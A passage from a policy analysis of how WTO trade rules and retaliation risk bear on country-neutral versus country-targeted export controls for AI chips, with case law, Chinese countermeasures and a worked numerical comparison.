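| XIII: equal administration of restrictions | Breach | No breach if officials treat destinations alike |
| XI: ban on export restrictions | Probably a breach towards State A | Probably a breach towards every member |
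| XX: general exceptions | Needs a reason that would also apply to other states | Weak if users in State E face no limits |
| XXI: security exception | Easier during an emergency involving State A | Harder to connect with one state's threat |

### Equal treatment of destinations

Under Article I, a member that gives any advantage to exports bound for one country must give it "immediately and unconditionally" to like exports bound for every other member. The article covers paperwork as well as duties. The single-country licence requires a permit for a chip bound for State A but not for the same chip bound for State B, so State A has a claim.

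Article I requires members to extend trade advantages "unconditionally", which is a problem for conduct tests. In a case about Canadian car tariffs, a WTO panel read the word to mean that a member may not make an advantage depend on the situation or conduct of other members. The Appellate Body later accepted conditions that do not worsen any member's competitive opportunities. A clause that cuts off trade with members that refuse inspections would probably still breach Article I, so at this stage of the analysis a conduct test fares no better than a rule that names countries.

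Article XIII applies the same principle to restrictions. A member may not restrict exports to one member unless it "similarly" restricts exports to all third countries. The WTO's *Article XIII Non-Discriminatory Administration of Quantitative Restrictions* describes how GATT panels interpreted that word in two disputes over Chilean apples. In 1980 a panel found that the European Economic Community had not restricted its suppliers similarly, because it suspended imports from Chile but negotiated voluntary limits with other southern-hemisphere countries. In 1989 another panel objected that the Community had stopped issuing licences for Chilean apples but not for apples from other countries. A chip agreement whose parties negotiated caps for one another but banned sales to State A would resemble the 1980 case. Moving State A's name to an annex would not help, since the GATT's executive secretary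 advised in 1961 that the same principles covered lists of countries.

The universal licence satisfies Articles I and XIII only if officials apply it evenly. In 2019 Japan stopped allowing bulk licences, which cover many shipments at once, for three chip-making materials going to South Korea, but kept them for other countries. South Korea complained under Article I but withdrew the case in March 2023, as the two governments repaired their relations, and no panel ruled on it.

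### Cars, coffee and seals

Canada's car tariffs show why neutral wording does not settle a claim under Article I. Canada charged 6.1 percent on imported cars but let certain manufacturers import them duty-free. The exemption did not depend on where the cars came from, but each company imported only its own makes and those of its affiliates. General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and Volvo qualified, while Toyota, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW did not. Canada had closed the list to new companies in 1989.

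Japan and the European Communities challenged the exemption in *Canada–Autos*. Canada replied that its terms were "origin-neutral" and that it should not be held responsible for private companies' choices of supplier. In 2000 the WTO's Appellate Body rejected this defence. It held that Article I covers discrimination in fact as well as in wording, and that in practice the exemption applied to cars from only a few countries. A chip rule that exempted a closed list of trusted cloud companies would face the same objection if those companies all came from the same few countries.

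Product definitions can also be discriminatory. Spain once charged a duty on the types of coffee that Brazil mainly sold it but let milder types in duty-free. A GATT panel found in 1981 that these were like products and that Spain had discriminated against Brazil. If State E set its chip threshold just below the one model that State A buys, a panel could ask whether the chips on either side of the line were like products.

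In *EC–Seal Products* (2014), the European Union defended a ban on seal products that exempted products from hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities. Nearly all of Greenland's seal products qualified for the exemption, while most of Canada's and Norway's did not. The EU argued that an unequal effect should not count as discrimination if it came from a legitimate regulatory distinction. According to *Sealing the Deal*, a commentary from the American Society of International Law, the WTO's Appellate Body rejected that argument and held that harm to competitive opportunities was enough to show discrimination.

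In the police exam case, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to adopt a test based on unequal effect because it feared that the test would threaten many ordinary laws. Trade judges could accept such a test because the GATT deals with purpose separately. A government whose rule has an unequal effect breaches Article I, but it may still justify the rule under an exception.

### A universal licence is still a restriction

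Article XI bans prohibitions and restrictions on exports, including those that governments impose through export licences. *WTO and Export Restrictions* (Marceau, 2016) explains that the Appellate Body does not count every burden as a restriction. The measure must limit the amount of trade, but a complainant can show this from the measure's design without counting lost sales.

A licence that officials must grant on request would therefore be safe, but a discretionary one would not. In 1999, a panel held that India's discretionary import licences were restrictions by nature. It relied on a 1988 GATT panel ruling that Japan had breached Article XI by taking up to three months to issue export licences for semiconductors going to countries other than the United States.

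By this reasoning, both of State E's licences breach Article XI. The single-country licence restricts only sales to State A, while the neutral licence restricts sales to every WTO member and so gives each of them a claim. Removing State A's name to comply with Article I would therefore increase the number of potential complainants under Article XI.

No panel has applied Article XI to export controls that a government adopted for security reasons. Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, considers it an open question whether the article covers them and gives arguments on each side. The United States could argue that the drafters meant only the licences that governments use to share out quotas. But since 2012 WTO members have had to report all their quantitative restrictions and name the provision that justifies each one, and the WTO's guidance lists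 the security exception among the possible justifications. A government would not need an exception for a measure that Article XI did not cover.

The amount of discretion officials have also matters. In *China–Raw Materials*, a panel accepted that a government may use licences to implement a restriction that an exception already justifies, but it objected to China's licences because officials could demand an unspecified number of "other" documents. A chip licence that listed the permitted grounds for refusal would therefore be easier to defend than one that did not.

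Article XI does not cover duties and taxes, so State E could tax chip exports instead of licensing them. According to Marceau, most experts think Article I would still require the same rate for every member. Sixteen members, including China and Russia, made commitments on export duties when they joined, and the US Constitution forbids export taxes. A tax would also not stop a military buyer willing to pay it.

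### Rare earths and the general exceptions

A government that breaches these articles can still win if its rule fits an exception. Article XX protects measures with certain aims, such as saving lives or conserving natural resources. Its opening words, known as the chapeau, forbid applying them as "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail" or as a disguised restriction on trade.

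China tried to use Article XX in *China–Rare Earths* to defend export limits that applied to every destination. Rare earths are seventeen metals that manufacturers use in magnets and electronics. China, which mined more than 90 percent of the world's supply, taxed their export and set annual quotas. The United States, the EU and Japan complained in March 2012. Jaffe notes that none of them invoked Article I. According to the legal news site Mondaq, China did not argue that its limits complied with Article XI. It said the quotas conserved a natural resource, a defence that Article XX(g) allows only if the government also restricts production or consumption at home.

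China lost before the panel and on appeal in 2014. ASIL's *WTO Law and the Right to Regulate* summarises the panel's objection that the limits hurt manufacturers in other countries and favoured their Chinese competitors. The Appellate Body held that a government must place real limits on domestic production or consumption that reinforce its limits on trade. It did not require an equal burden on foreigners and locals, but it found it hard to imagine that a measure much harsher on foreigners could qualify. Bond and Trachtman (2016), in *China–Rare Earths*, argue that judges should test for this discrimination under the chapeau. China dropped the quotas in early 2015 and justified its 2025 rare earth licences on security grounds instead.

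China's quotas treated all foreign buyers alike, but they failed because they treated them differently from Chinese manufacturers. State E's universal licence also treats foreign and domestic buyers differently if its own AI developers can buy as many chips as they like.

Chips are not a natural resource, so State E would more likely rely on Article XX(b), which covers measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". A panel would work through it in four steps:

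1. State E must show that the rule aims to protect life or health. Panels allow governments some latitude here, but in *China–Raw Materials* the panel wanted more than a list of measures that mentioned the environment.
2. The panel weighs the importance of that aim, the rule's contribution to it and the amount of trade it restricts.
3. The complaining member may propose alternatives that restrict trade less and protect life equally well. State E must explain why it could not reasonably use them.
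4. State E must pass the chapeau's test on discrimination.

A government can pass the second step even if the danger has not yet caused a disaster. In *Brazil–Retreaded Tyres*, the Appellate Body allowed a government to show a measure's contribution through projections, or through reasoning from hypotheses tested against evidence. But the panels in both Chinese cases also required China to account for any increase in domestic use. If State E fears that any powerful AI system could cause a catastrophe, withholding chips from foreigners while selling them to its own developers does little to reduce that danger.

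At the fourth step, naming State A becomes a disadvantage again, because State E must show that conditions in State A differ from those elsewhere. A conduct test does much better here than under Article I. The United States banned shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles as it did. In 1998 the Appellate Body found the ban arbitrary, partly because American officials had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but had not made the same effort with the Asian complainants. The United States then made its standard more flexible and pursued talks with those complainants, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban.

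The EU's exemption for indigenous seal hunts failed at the same step. According to *Indigenous Interests and the Chapeau of Article XX*, the Appellate Body faulted the EU for not helping Canadian Inuit use the exemption as it had helped Greenlandic Inuit. By that standard, State E could require inspections before selling chips but would have to offer State A the same help in meeting the requirement as it gave friendly states.

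### Who decides what counts as an emergency

Article XXI, the security exception, has no chapeau. It lets a member take any action that it "considers necessary" for its essential security interests, as long as the action falls into one of three groups:

- It relates to nuclear materials.
- It relates to trade in arms, or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military.
- The member takes it in time of war or "other emergency in international relations".

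A separate paragraph protects actions that the UN Charter requires. If the UN Security Council ordered states to restrict chips, they could obey without breaching the GATT, whether or not the order named anyone.

Governments avoided testing the exception for seventy years. According to Jaffe, Czechoslovakia complained in 1949 that the United States required export licences for only some destinations. The American delegate answered that Article I did not demand uniform formalities for security restrictions. The other members declined to examine Article I and rejected the complaint under the exceptions by 17 votes to 1, with only Czechoslovakia supporting it.

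A panel first interpreted Article XXI in *Russia–Traffic in Transit* in 2019. After invading Crimea, Russia had restricted goods that crossed its territory from Ukraine to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia claimed that it alone could judge its security needs, and the United States largely agreed, but the panel rejected this claim. Völkerrechtsblog's *Crossfire Commerce* explains that the panel read "which it considers" as applying only to the word "necessary", so whether an emergency exists is an objective question for the panel. A member may define its own security interests in good faith, but its measures must be plausibly connected to them. The panel found that Russia's restrictions met these conditions and that responsibility for the emergency was irrelevant, so Russia won even though it had invaded Ukraine.

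The United States lost under the same approach in *US–Origin Marking* (2022). After China tightened its control over Hong Kong, American officials required importers to label goods from Hong Kong as made in "China". The panel found that this breached the GATT's rule on equal marking by treating Hong Kong's goods worse than other countries'. The panel defined an emergency as a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations between states. The United States and others were highly concerned about human rights in Hong Kong, but the panel held that the situation had not reached the "requisite gravity", according to The Star's *WTO rules for Hong Kong in its trade dispute with US* (2022).

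### Does an emergency favour a targeted rule?

An emergency usually involves particular states, so a measure against one of them should be easier to connect to the emergency than a measure against all states. If so, naming State A would help justify a measure under Article XXI, although it makes the measure harder to defend under Articles I and XIII.

Some rulings support this argument. Saudi Arabia cut off relations with Qatar in 2017, and in 2020 a panel judged two of its policies under an identically worded exception for intellectual property. Saudi Arabia had made it difficult or impossible for Qataris to hire local lawyers and protect their rights in its courts. The panel excused this because a government that cuts off another state may plausibly avoid contact with its citizens. Saudi Arabia had also refused to prosecute a broadcaster that pirated programmes from a Qatari network, including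 material owned by companies elsewhere. The panel saw no plausible link between that refusal and Saudi Arabia's security. In 2022 another panel ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium from most of the world. The United States claimed it needed to preserve industries important to its security, but the panel found no emergency in international relations.

These rulings do not establish a preference for rules that name countries. American officials targeted Hong Kong by name and lost, because a precise target does not help without an emergency. The text requires only that a member take its action "in time of" an emergency, and the plausibility test is undemanding. State E could argue that smugglers would route chips to State A through other countries, and evidence of this would make a universal licence plausible too. But State E would lose this defence when the emergency ended,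 so a permanent universal licence would need another justification.

The United States would also find it hard to prove an emergency with China. Kim (2025) interprets the rulings as limiting the exception to war or a complete break in diplomatic, trade and political relations. The panel in the Hong Kong case used a slightly broader standard, a "near-breakdown" in relations, but either standard is hard to meet while the two countries trade hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of goods a year.

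Jaffe thinks that the United States would do better to rely on the clause about military supplies, which does not require an emergency. He draws on Kentaro Ikeda, who proposes considering how likely the item is to reach a military, how sensitive it is, and whether the country restricting it faces military tension. Reuters has reported that Chinese military bodies obtained Nvidia chips despite the American ban, which would help the American case on the first consideration. Svetlicinii and Su call the clause a new battleground in *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT*, and no panel has yet defined its limits.

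The military-supply clause applies based on a good's purpose, so it fits a neutral rule on powerful chips nearly as well as a targeted one. It would not cover a rule meant to stop a civilian laboratory from causing an accident. An agreement with that aim would rely on Article XX, and its parties would have to restrict their own developers as well.

### Cloud services and models

A company can give foreigners access to AI without exporting anything physical, by renting them computing power or by running a model on its own machines to answer their queries. These are services, so a different treaty applies, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS).

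The GATS has no equivalent of the GATT's Article XI, which generally bans export restrictions. Its rule on equal treatment, Article II, protects other members' services and the companies that supply them. If State E forbids its own cloud companies to serve customers in State A, both the service and the supplier belong to State E, so State A would struggle to show a breach. State A could argue that the ban harms its software companies, which need computing power to serve foreign customers, but that would be a novel claim.

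Neutral wording matters more when a government keeps foreign AI out. A law that banned State A's chatbots but admitted State B's would breach Article II of the GATS unless it fitted one of that agreement's exceptions, which resemble those of the GATT. The Appellate Body held in 1997, in a dispute about bananas, that Article II also covers discrimination in fact. A chatbot law that named no country could therefore still breach Article II if its conditions in practice excluded only State A's companies.

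One rule can fall under both treaties, according to the course notes of the Jean Monnet Program (2006), a trade law programme at New York University. The American rule of November 2026 restricts chips because of the remote computing that a data centre will sell. A complainant could treat it as a limit on goods and challenge it under the GATT's stricter ban. Model weights are harder to classify. A disk that holds them is a good, but WTO members have never agreed whether a downloaded file is a good or a service.

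### China's complaint and the missing judges

China filed a WTO complaint (DS615) against the American chip controls on 12 December 2022. It requested consultations, the talks that must come before a panel, and widened the complaint in 2023 and again in January 2025. China claims that the controls breach Articles I and XI of the GATT and that the United States administers the controls unfairly. It also brings claims under the agreements on investment, patents and services.

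According to Jaffe, China does not need to show a lost sale, because it can challenge the controls as a general policy. China points out that American officials usually refuse licences for companies on the Entity List, and that an updated version of the American rules presumed that licences to export to countries other than China would be approved. The United States agreed to talks with China but insisted that no WTO panel may review national security. It let Taiwan join the talks as a major chip supplier and turned down Russia.

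When Jaffe published his article in 2026, the case had not gone to a panel. China could have obtained one at any time, since only a consensus of all WTO members can block a complainant's request. It may have held back because it justifies its own export controls on security grounds, and a narrow reading of Article XXI would bind it too. A victory would also have been hard to enforce. The United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which has had too few judges to hear a case since December 2019. According to a notice in WTO panel reports, members cannot consider an appealed report for adoption until the appeal is over, so a government that loses can appeal and leave the case unfinished.

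The United States did this with the Hong Kong ruling. A spokesman for its trade office had already said the country did not intend to remove the labelling requirement and would not "cede" its judgment on security to the WTO. Lee (2025) describes the block on appointments as a further barrier to settling such disputes.

Although the WTO has no working appeals court, the EU, China, Japan and other members have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration. China could therefore take a complaint about Dutch or Japanese controls on chip-making machines to a final ruling, which it could not do against the United States. This gives American allies a reason to prefer country-neutral wording, because State A would then have no easy claim under Article I. They would still need an exception for the breach of Article XI.

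Some trade specialists have proposed that panels stop judging security claims. Any government could then invoke the exception, and members that lost trade as a result could immediately raise matching barriers. State E's liability would depend on how much trade its licence stopped. A single-country licence would expose State E to retaliation from State A, while a universal licence could expose it to retaliation from every country whose imports fell as a result.

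## Does neutral wording prevent retaliation?

Governments that fear retaliation often avoid naming the target state in a rule, hoping to give it less reason to retaliate. China's response to export controls on chip-making machines offers some evidence of whether this works. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan all introduced such controls in 2022 and 2023, but only the United States named China.

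### Three controls on chip-making machines

The American announcement of October 2022 referred to China 20 times, according to Reuters' *As Japan aligns with U.S. chip curbs on China*. Some officials in Tokyo feared that such a combative approach would needlessly provoke Beijing.

Japan began to require licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023. Its trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said that the controls "apply to all regions and are not meant to target any one country", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Japan tightens chip gear exports as U.S. seeks to contain China*. But Japan applied stricter procedures to about 160 destinations, including China, than to the 42 territories it recognised as having adequate controls of their own, which included the United States, South Korea and Taiwan (CNN, 2023). The Dutch measure followed in September.

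China treated both the Dutch and Japanese measures as hostile. In March 2023, while the Dutch were still drafting their rules, China's ambassador in The Hague warned that the limits "will not be without consequences" (Bermingham, *Beijing envoy warns Dutch of retaliation for chip curbs*). The day after the Dutch published the rules, China's commerce ministry told them to "refrain from abusing export control measures" (Zhou, *China hits out at US ‘coercion’ after Dutch move*). The ministry also called Japan's controls "an abuse" (South China Morning Post, *Tech war*). When the Dutch tightened their rules again, effective in April 2025, the ministry expressed "serious concerns" and reminded the Netherlands of its duties as a WTO member (Global Times, *China expresses serious concerns about Dutch government's chip-related export controls*, 2025).

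China responded more strongly to the United States than to the Netherlands or Japan. It filed its WTO complaint against the United States in December 2022, and in May 2023 it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, an American memory chip maker. In December 2024 it banned several mineral exports to the United States. It protested the Dutch and Japanese chip controls but took no measure in response that named either country.

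The Dutch and Japanese rules were also milder than the American ones. Japan did not control the re-export of its machines from one foreign country to another, according to Hogan Lovells' *Japan's new chip equipment export rules take effect*. The American rules covered some foreign-made goods and barred Americans from helping China's advanced chip factories. ASML's sales in China rose from €2.9 billion in 2022 to €7.3 billion in 2023 and €10.2 billion in 2024, although Dutch licensing began in September 2023. Because China was buying more Dutch machines every year, it had less reason to retaliate against the Netherlands.

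### The ally that wanted a harsher rule

The mild Dutch rules caused friction with Washington. In October 2023 the United States extended its own controls to an ASML machine that Dutch rules still allowed the company to export, if the machine contained American parts, and members of the Dutch parliament demanded an explanation (The Next Web (2023)). In September 2024 the Dutch government expanded its licence requirement to cover exports of all of ASML's immersion machines. China's commerce ministry responded that the United States was coercing other countries to preserve its "global hegemony" (van Gerven (2024), *China condemns Dutch move to copy US export rules*).

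American officials were still dissatisfied. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, complained that allies were "backfilling", or selling China what American companies could not. *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* (van Gerven, 2025) reported that he threatened unilateral action if the Netherlands and Japan did not comply. The Match Act, the bill that would ban all immersion DUV exports to China, would also create ways to pressure partner countries. The Dutch trade minister objected to "cooperation by force", according to Bits&Chips.

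This pressure makes the comparison harder to interpret. Beijing could see that the Dutch were reluctant, and its foreign ministry said the United States used "all sorts of pretexts to cajole" other countries into joining a blockade (Mobile World Live). Beijing had a reason to treat the Dutch leniently, whatever the wording of their rules, because harsh treatment might have pushed them closer to Washington.

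### An order against one company

The Netherlands singled out a Chinese-owned company in 2025, and China retaliated within days. On 30 September the Dutch economics minister invoked a 1952 emergency supply law to gain power over decisions at Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen owned by the Chinese group Wingtech. He feared that its technology and production would leave Europe. On 4 October China barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting finished chips. The company sends most of its chips to China for packaging, so carmakers on several continents soon ran short. In November China began to exempt exports for civilian use, and the minister suspended his order on 19 November.

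Both measures came from the Dutch government, but the Nexperia order was far more intrusive than an export licence because it let a minister overrule a company's owner. China may also have been responding to the United States as well as the Netherlands. A day before the Dutch order, the United States had extended its Entity List to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies, and Wingtech was on that list.

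China also had more leverage over the Dutch in this dispute. It could stop shipments from Nexperia's packaging plant with little harm to its own industry, whereas no Chinese company could replace ASML's best machines.

### Gallium for everyone, then for everyone except America

China has used both kinds of wording in its own export controls. It refines almost all the world's gallium and more than half of its germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch published their chip controls, China announced that from 1 August exporters of either metal would need a licence. A commerce ministry spokesperson said the measure was not a ban and did not target any specific country. *US, EU informed about exports controls on gallium, germanium* (2023), an article in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, reported this statement but also acknowledged that people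 widely saw the measure as a response to Western chip restrictions.

Chinese customs recorded exports of about 5 tonnes of forged gallium products and 8 tonnes of forged germanium products in July 2023, and none in August. The drop was partly due to timing, because buyers had stocked up before the licence requirement took effect and the ministry had not yet processed the first applications. Exports to other countries resumed as officials approved licences, but customs recorded no shipments of either metal to the United States from January to October 2024. A year earlier the United States had been among the five largest buyers. A licence requirement that named no country had therefore stopped direct trade in both metals with the United States.

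China named the United States only after that. On 2 December 2024 the United States announced new chip controls and many additions to the Entity List. China issued a notice the next day, which CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024) translates in full:

- The first clause bans exports of dual-use items to American military users or for military uses.
- The second says that China will not, in principle, permit exports of gallium, germanium, antimony or superhard materials to the United States, and it tightens checks on graphite.
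- A further provision holds people and companies in any country liable if they pass Chinese-made items to American buyers.

For gallium and germanium, the notice mostly confirmed what licensing officials were already doing. Buyers of antimony, which armies use in ammunition, got around the ban on exports to a named country. Between December 2024 and April 2025, American companies imported more than 3,800 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico, more than in almost all of the previous three years combined, which suggests that traders were rerouting Chinese supplies.

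Naming the United States made the ban easier to bargain over. China suspended the second clause for a year in November 2025, and later extended the suspension to 27 January 2027 (Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026)). Analysts linked the length of the extension to the current US-China trade truce (Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026)). The ban on sales to American military users stayed in force (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)). So did the 2023 licence requirement, which China had not aimed at any particular country, so it had no single partner to bargain with over lifting it.

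### What Chinese law treats as a provocation

Several Chinese laws authorise countermeasures, and only some of them depend on whether a foreign measure is discriminatory.

| Law | Trigger | Permitted response |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Trade Law, revised version in force since March 2026 | Another country's discriminatory trade restrictions on China | Corresponding measures |
| Unreliable Entity List rules, 2020 | A foreign company cuts off or discriminates against a Chinese one, or endangers China's sovereignty, security or development interests | Limits on its trade with China and investment there |
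| Export Control Law, 2020, Article 48 | Another country abuses export controls and endangers China's security and interests | Reciprocal measures |
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, 2021 | Discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens or organisations, as part of efforts to contain China or interfere in its affairs | Visa refusals, asset freezes and bans on dealings |

Neutral wording is most useful against retaliation laws that mention discrimination. China opened its first "anti-discrimination" investigation in September 2024, after Canada put a 100 percent surtax on Chinese electric cars. The following March it imposed tariffs on Canadian canola oil, peas, pork and seafood, and lifted some of them in 2026. In September 2025 it opened another investigation, into American chip measures. Canada and the United States had both named China in their measures. The Dutch and Japanese chip controls,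 which did not name China, led to no such investigation when they took effect.

However, a government can't rely on this distinction. The laws do not say that a measure must name China to be discriminatory, and the ministries' decisions to impose countermeasures under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law are final. Article 15 of that law also covers any conduct that endangers China's sovereignty, security or development interests, whether or not it is discriminatory. Article 48 of the Export Control Law applies to the "abuse" of export controls, and the commerce ministry used that word about both the Dutch and the Japanese controls. The ministry could have relied on Article 48 against either country, so its restraint was a political choice.

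Neutral wording may protect companies from retaliation more than it protects their governments. Under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, a Chinese company can sue anyone who carries out a foreign country's discriminatory measures against it. A Dutch supplier that refused to ship without a licence could answer that it needs one for customers in every country outside the European Union. An American supplier that refused a Chinese company on the Entity List could not make that argument. Rules that the State Council issued in March 2025 increased the law's risk to companies by letting officials restrict a target's trade, investment and access to data.

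### The countermeasures of August 2026

In August 2026 China responded to American measures that combined neutral and targeted wording. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, had restricted drones, routers, testing laboratories, submarine cables, advanced robots and power inverters on security grounds. On 31 July, a day after officials from the two countries held trade talks by video, the Department of Homeland Security added more than 40 Chinese entities to a list of companies it associates with forced labour.

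Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026) lists what China did in return:

- It tightened controls on exports of drones and their key parts to the United States.
- It told Chinese certification bodies to stop using American ones for follow-up factory inspections.
- It put American compliance-testing companies on its countermeasure list.
- It added six other American entities to that list.
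- It opened a national security investigation into imports of office printers and copiers.

The FCC's drone restriction is a good test because its wording was broad. In December 2025 the FCC stopped approving new drone models made in any foreign country. Most drones sold in the United States came from China, mainly from DJI, and Congress had already named DJI and its Chinese rival Autel in the law behind the restriction. The Chinese ministry still described the FCC's measures as restrictions "against China" and named the United States in its response on drones.

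China's reasons make it hard to say which American measure provoked it most. The ministry complained most sharply about the named list of 31 July and its timing, but it also said that the FCC had repeatedly restricted Chinese business since the two presidents met in Busan in October 2025. Each measure added to the number of restrictions, however it was worded.

### Two ways to exclude Huawei

Australia and Sweden both kept the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE out of their 5G phone networks. Their restrictions were almost the same, so severity varies less in this pair than in the chip cases. In August 2018 Australia warned phone companies about suppliers "likely to be subject to extrajudicial directions from a foreign government", without naming any. Sweden's telecoms regulator named both companies in October 2020, in the conditions for a spectrum auction.

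Both countries lost business in China. From May 2020 China restricted Australian barley, wine and coal, among other goods. The main cause was probably Australia's call for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, but the list of fourteen grievances that the Chinese embassy gave Australian journalists that November included the 5G decision. The Swedish equipment maker Ericsson had warned that it might suffer for Sweden's decision, and in July 2021 its share of a large China Mobile contract dropped from about 11 percent to 2 percent.

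China punished Sweden more directly, for a ban that named its targets, but it punished Australia much more heavily overall, for a set of grievances that included a neutrally worded rule. These cases suggest that neutral wording delays retaliation for a single rule, but that the restricted state can still cite the rule as a grievance later.

### Europe's gatekeepers

Powerful democracies also retaliate against neutral rules. The European Union's Digital Markets Act regulates large online platforms, which it calls "gatekeepers". A company qualifies on size if it meets these tests:

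1. It had a yearly turnover in the EU of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of €75 billion in the last year.
2. It runs a core service, such as a search engine or an app store, with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.

Five of the seven companies that the European Commission had designated are American (Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft), according to ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank that takes the American companies' side. The other two are China's ByteDance and Europe's Booking.com. ITIF argues that governments should expect retaliation for a law that burdens one country's companies so heavily, however it is worded.

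The thresholds also raise suspicion. The Commission proposed €6.5 billion and €65 billion, and legislators raised both figures, which made it harder for smaller companies to qualify. In 2021 Andreas Schwab, who led the European Parliament's work on the law, said it should not add a European gatekeeper just to please President Biden. His remark is consistent with a plan to regulate only the largest platforms, but it also shows that lawmakers knew which countries' companies the law would cover.

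Fines under a general law led the United States to threaten named European firms that had nothing to do with that law. The Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the act in April 2025. That September it fined Google about $3.5 billion under ordinary antitrust law, and President Trump responded by threatening an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, as Fortnam (2025) reported in *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*. In December the US Trade Representative (USTR) threatened fees or restrictions on foreign services. It named European companies that had enjoyed access to the American market, including DHL, SAP and the AI developer Mistral, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*.

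On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million for favouring its own services. The next day Trump announced a formal investigation and predicted a "substantial" tariff (Superville and Binkley, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). The Commission replied that it was willing to talk but would keep its regulatory "autonomy" (Euronews, *EU seeks dialogue with US as tensions rise after Google fine*, 2026). One Commission source told Il Sole 24 Ore that "our rules are impartial" and pointed out that the Commission had issued TikTok a yellow card the same day.

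The word "impartial" offers limited protection under Section 301, which covers foreign practices that are "unjustifiable", "unreasonable" or "discriminatory". ITIF explains that a practice can be unreasonable without breaking any international commitment, so a government that disproved discrimination could still face tariffs. Like China's reference to "abuse", the "unreasonable" category gives officials a second ground that does not depend on how the foreign rule is worded.

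The timing suggests that wording had little to do with the threats. The act's neutral text was the same when it took effect in 2022 and when the Commission named the first gatekeepers in 2023, but neither event led to a Section 301 case. The threats came after the fines and after Trump returned to office. His government was also using tariffs widely. The day before he announced the investigation, it imposed duties of at least 10 percent on about 60 trading partners, including the EU, over forced labour, according to Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine*.

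### Cost, timing and leverage

The timing of China's response also counts against a simple link between naming and retaliation. American chip rules had named China since October 2022, but China waited more than two years to ban mineral exports to the United States by name, and then did so within a day of a new American package. That package was larger than earlier ones. China was also better prepared, because its detailed regulations on dual-use exports had taken effect on 1 December 2024, two days before it announced the ban.

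China's dependence on foreign suppliers explains some of its restraint. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* found that Chinese companies supplied only 9.6 percent of the chip-making equipment bought in China in 2023, or 15 percent by another estimate. If China had retaliated seriously against the Netherlands, it could have lost access to the machines, parts and repairs that Dutch rules still allowed. It was careful with the United States for the same reason, restricting its own mineral exports but still buying the American chip-making tools it needed.

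The neutral wording of the rules did not reassure Chinese companies, which prepared for what they thought a government might do next. CSIS found that sales by the leading Dutch and Japanese toolmakers, like those of the American ones, grew faster in China than in the rest of the world. Chinese chipmakers were most likely buying early because they expected tighter controls. In 2019, before any significant American control applied to it, the chipmaker Yangtze Memory had assigned hundreds of staff to replacing American equipment.

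Neutral wording probably reduces retaliation a little. It denies the restricted state its easiest legal argument and lets that state accept a mild rule without appearing to accept an insult. The Dutch and Japanese cases fit this account, but they fit equally well with the view that China spared two reluctant suppliers whose machines it needed. Nothing in the record suggests that neutral wording would prevent retaliation if a rule seriously harmed a state with the means to respond.

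In an AI agreement with many parties, the restricted state could choose which to punish, and it would probably pick one it could hurt with little harm to itself. Smaller exporters therefore have the most to gain from neutral wording. Neutral wording would make it easier for the restricted state to direct its anger at the government that led the negotiations, as China did in 2023, and that might make countries like the Netherlands more willing to join.

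## Whom do neutral rules catch by mistake, and whom do targeted rules miss?

A licence rule that doesn't name the rival it is aimed at also covers all the country's other customers, so neutral licences tend to be overbroad. Targeted licences tend to be underinclusive, because a dangerous buyer can order through somebody the rule doesn't name. Which error is worse depends on how often buyers reroute their orders, how well officials spot dangerous buyers, and how much harm a missed shipment does.

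### A thousand shipments

In a hypothetical example, a country exports 1,000 shipments of a chip each year, 20 of them dangerous. Under a neutral licence, officials review all 1,000. Under a targeted licence, they review only the 60 addressed to State A, of which 12 are dangerous. Smugglers have rerouted the other 8 through countries that the rule does not name. Assume for now that officials detect every dangerous shipment they review and delay every harmless one.

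| | Neutral licence | Targeted licence |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments reviewed | 1,000 | 60 |
| Harmless shipments delayed | 980 | 48 |
| Dangerous shipments stopped | 20 | 12 |
| Dangerous shipments missed | 0 | 8 |

The neutral licence stops 8 more dangerous shipments but delays 932 more harmless ones. It is therefore better only if missing one dangerous shipment does more harm than about 117 delays (932 / 8). A government would readily accept that trade-off if it thought a single shipment could help to kill thousands of people, but it might not if its concern were spare parts for army trucks.

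The assumption of perfect detection favours the neutral licence, whose officials have almost 17 times as many files to read. Suppose they detect only 70 percent of the dangerous shipments, while officials under the targeted licence, with 60 files, detect 95 percent. The neutral licence then stops 14 on average and the targeted one stops 11.4. The neutral licence still causes 932 extra delays but stops only 2.6 more dangerous shipments, so it is preferable only if a miss does more harm than about 358 delays. If its detection rate fell to 57 percent, it would stop no more dangerous shipments than the targeted licence and would have no advantage, however harmful a miss was.

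More rerouting has the opposite effect. If smugglers moved another six dangerous shipments out of the targeted licence's reach, it would miss 14 in total. With perfect detection, the neutral licence would then be better whenever one missed shipment did more harm than about 67 delays.

### Magnets for everyone

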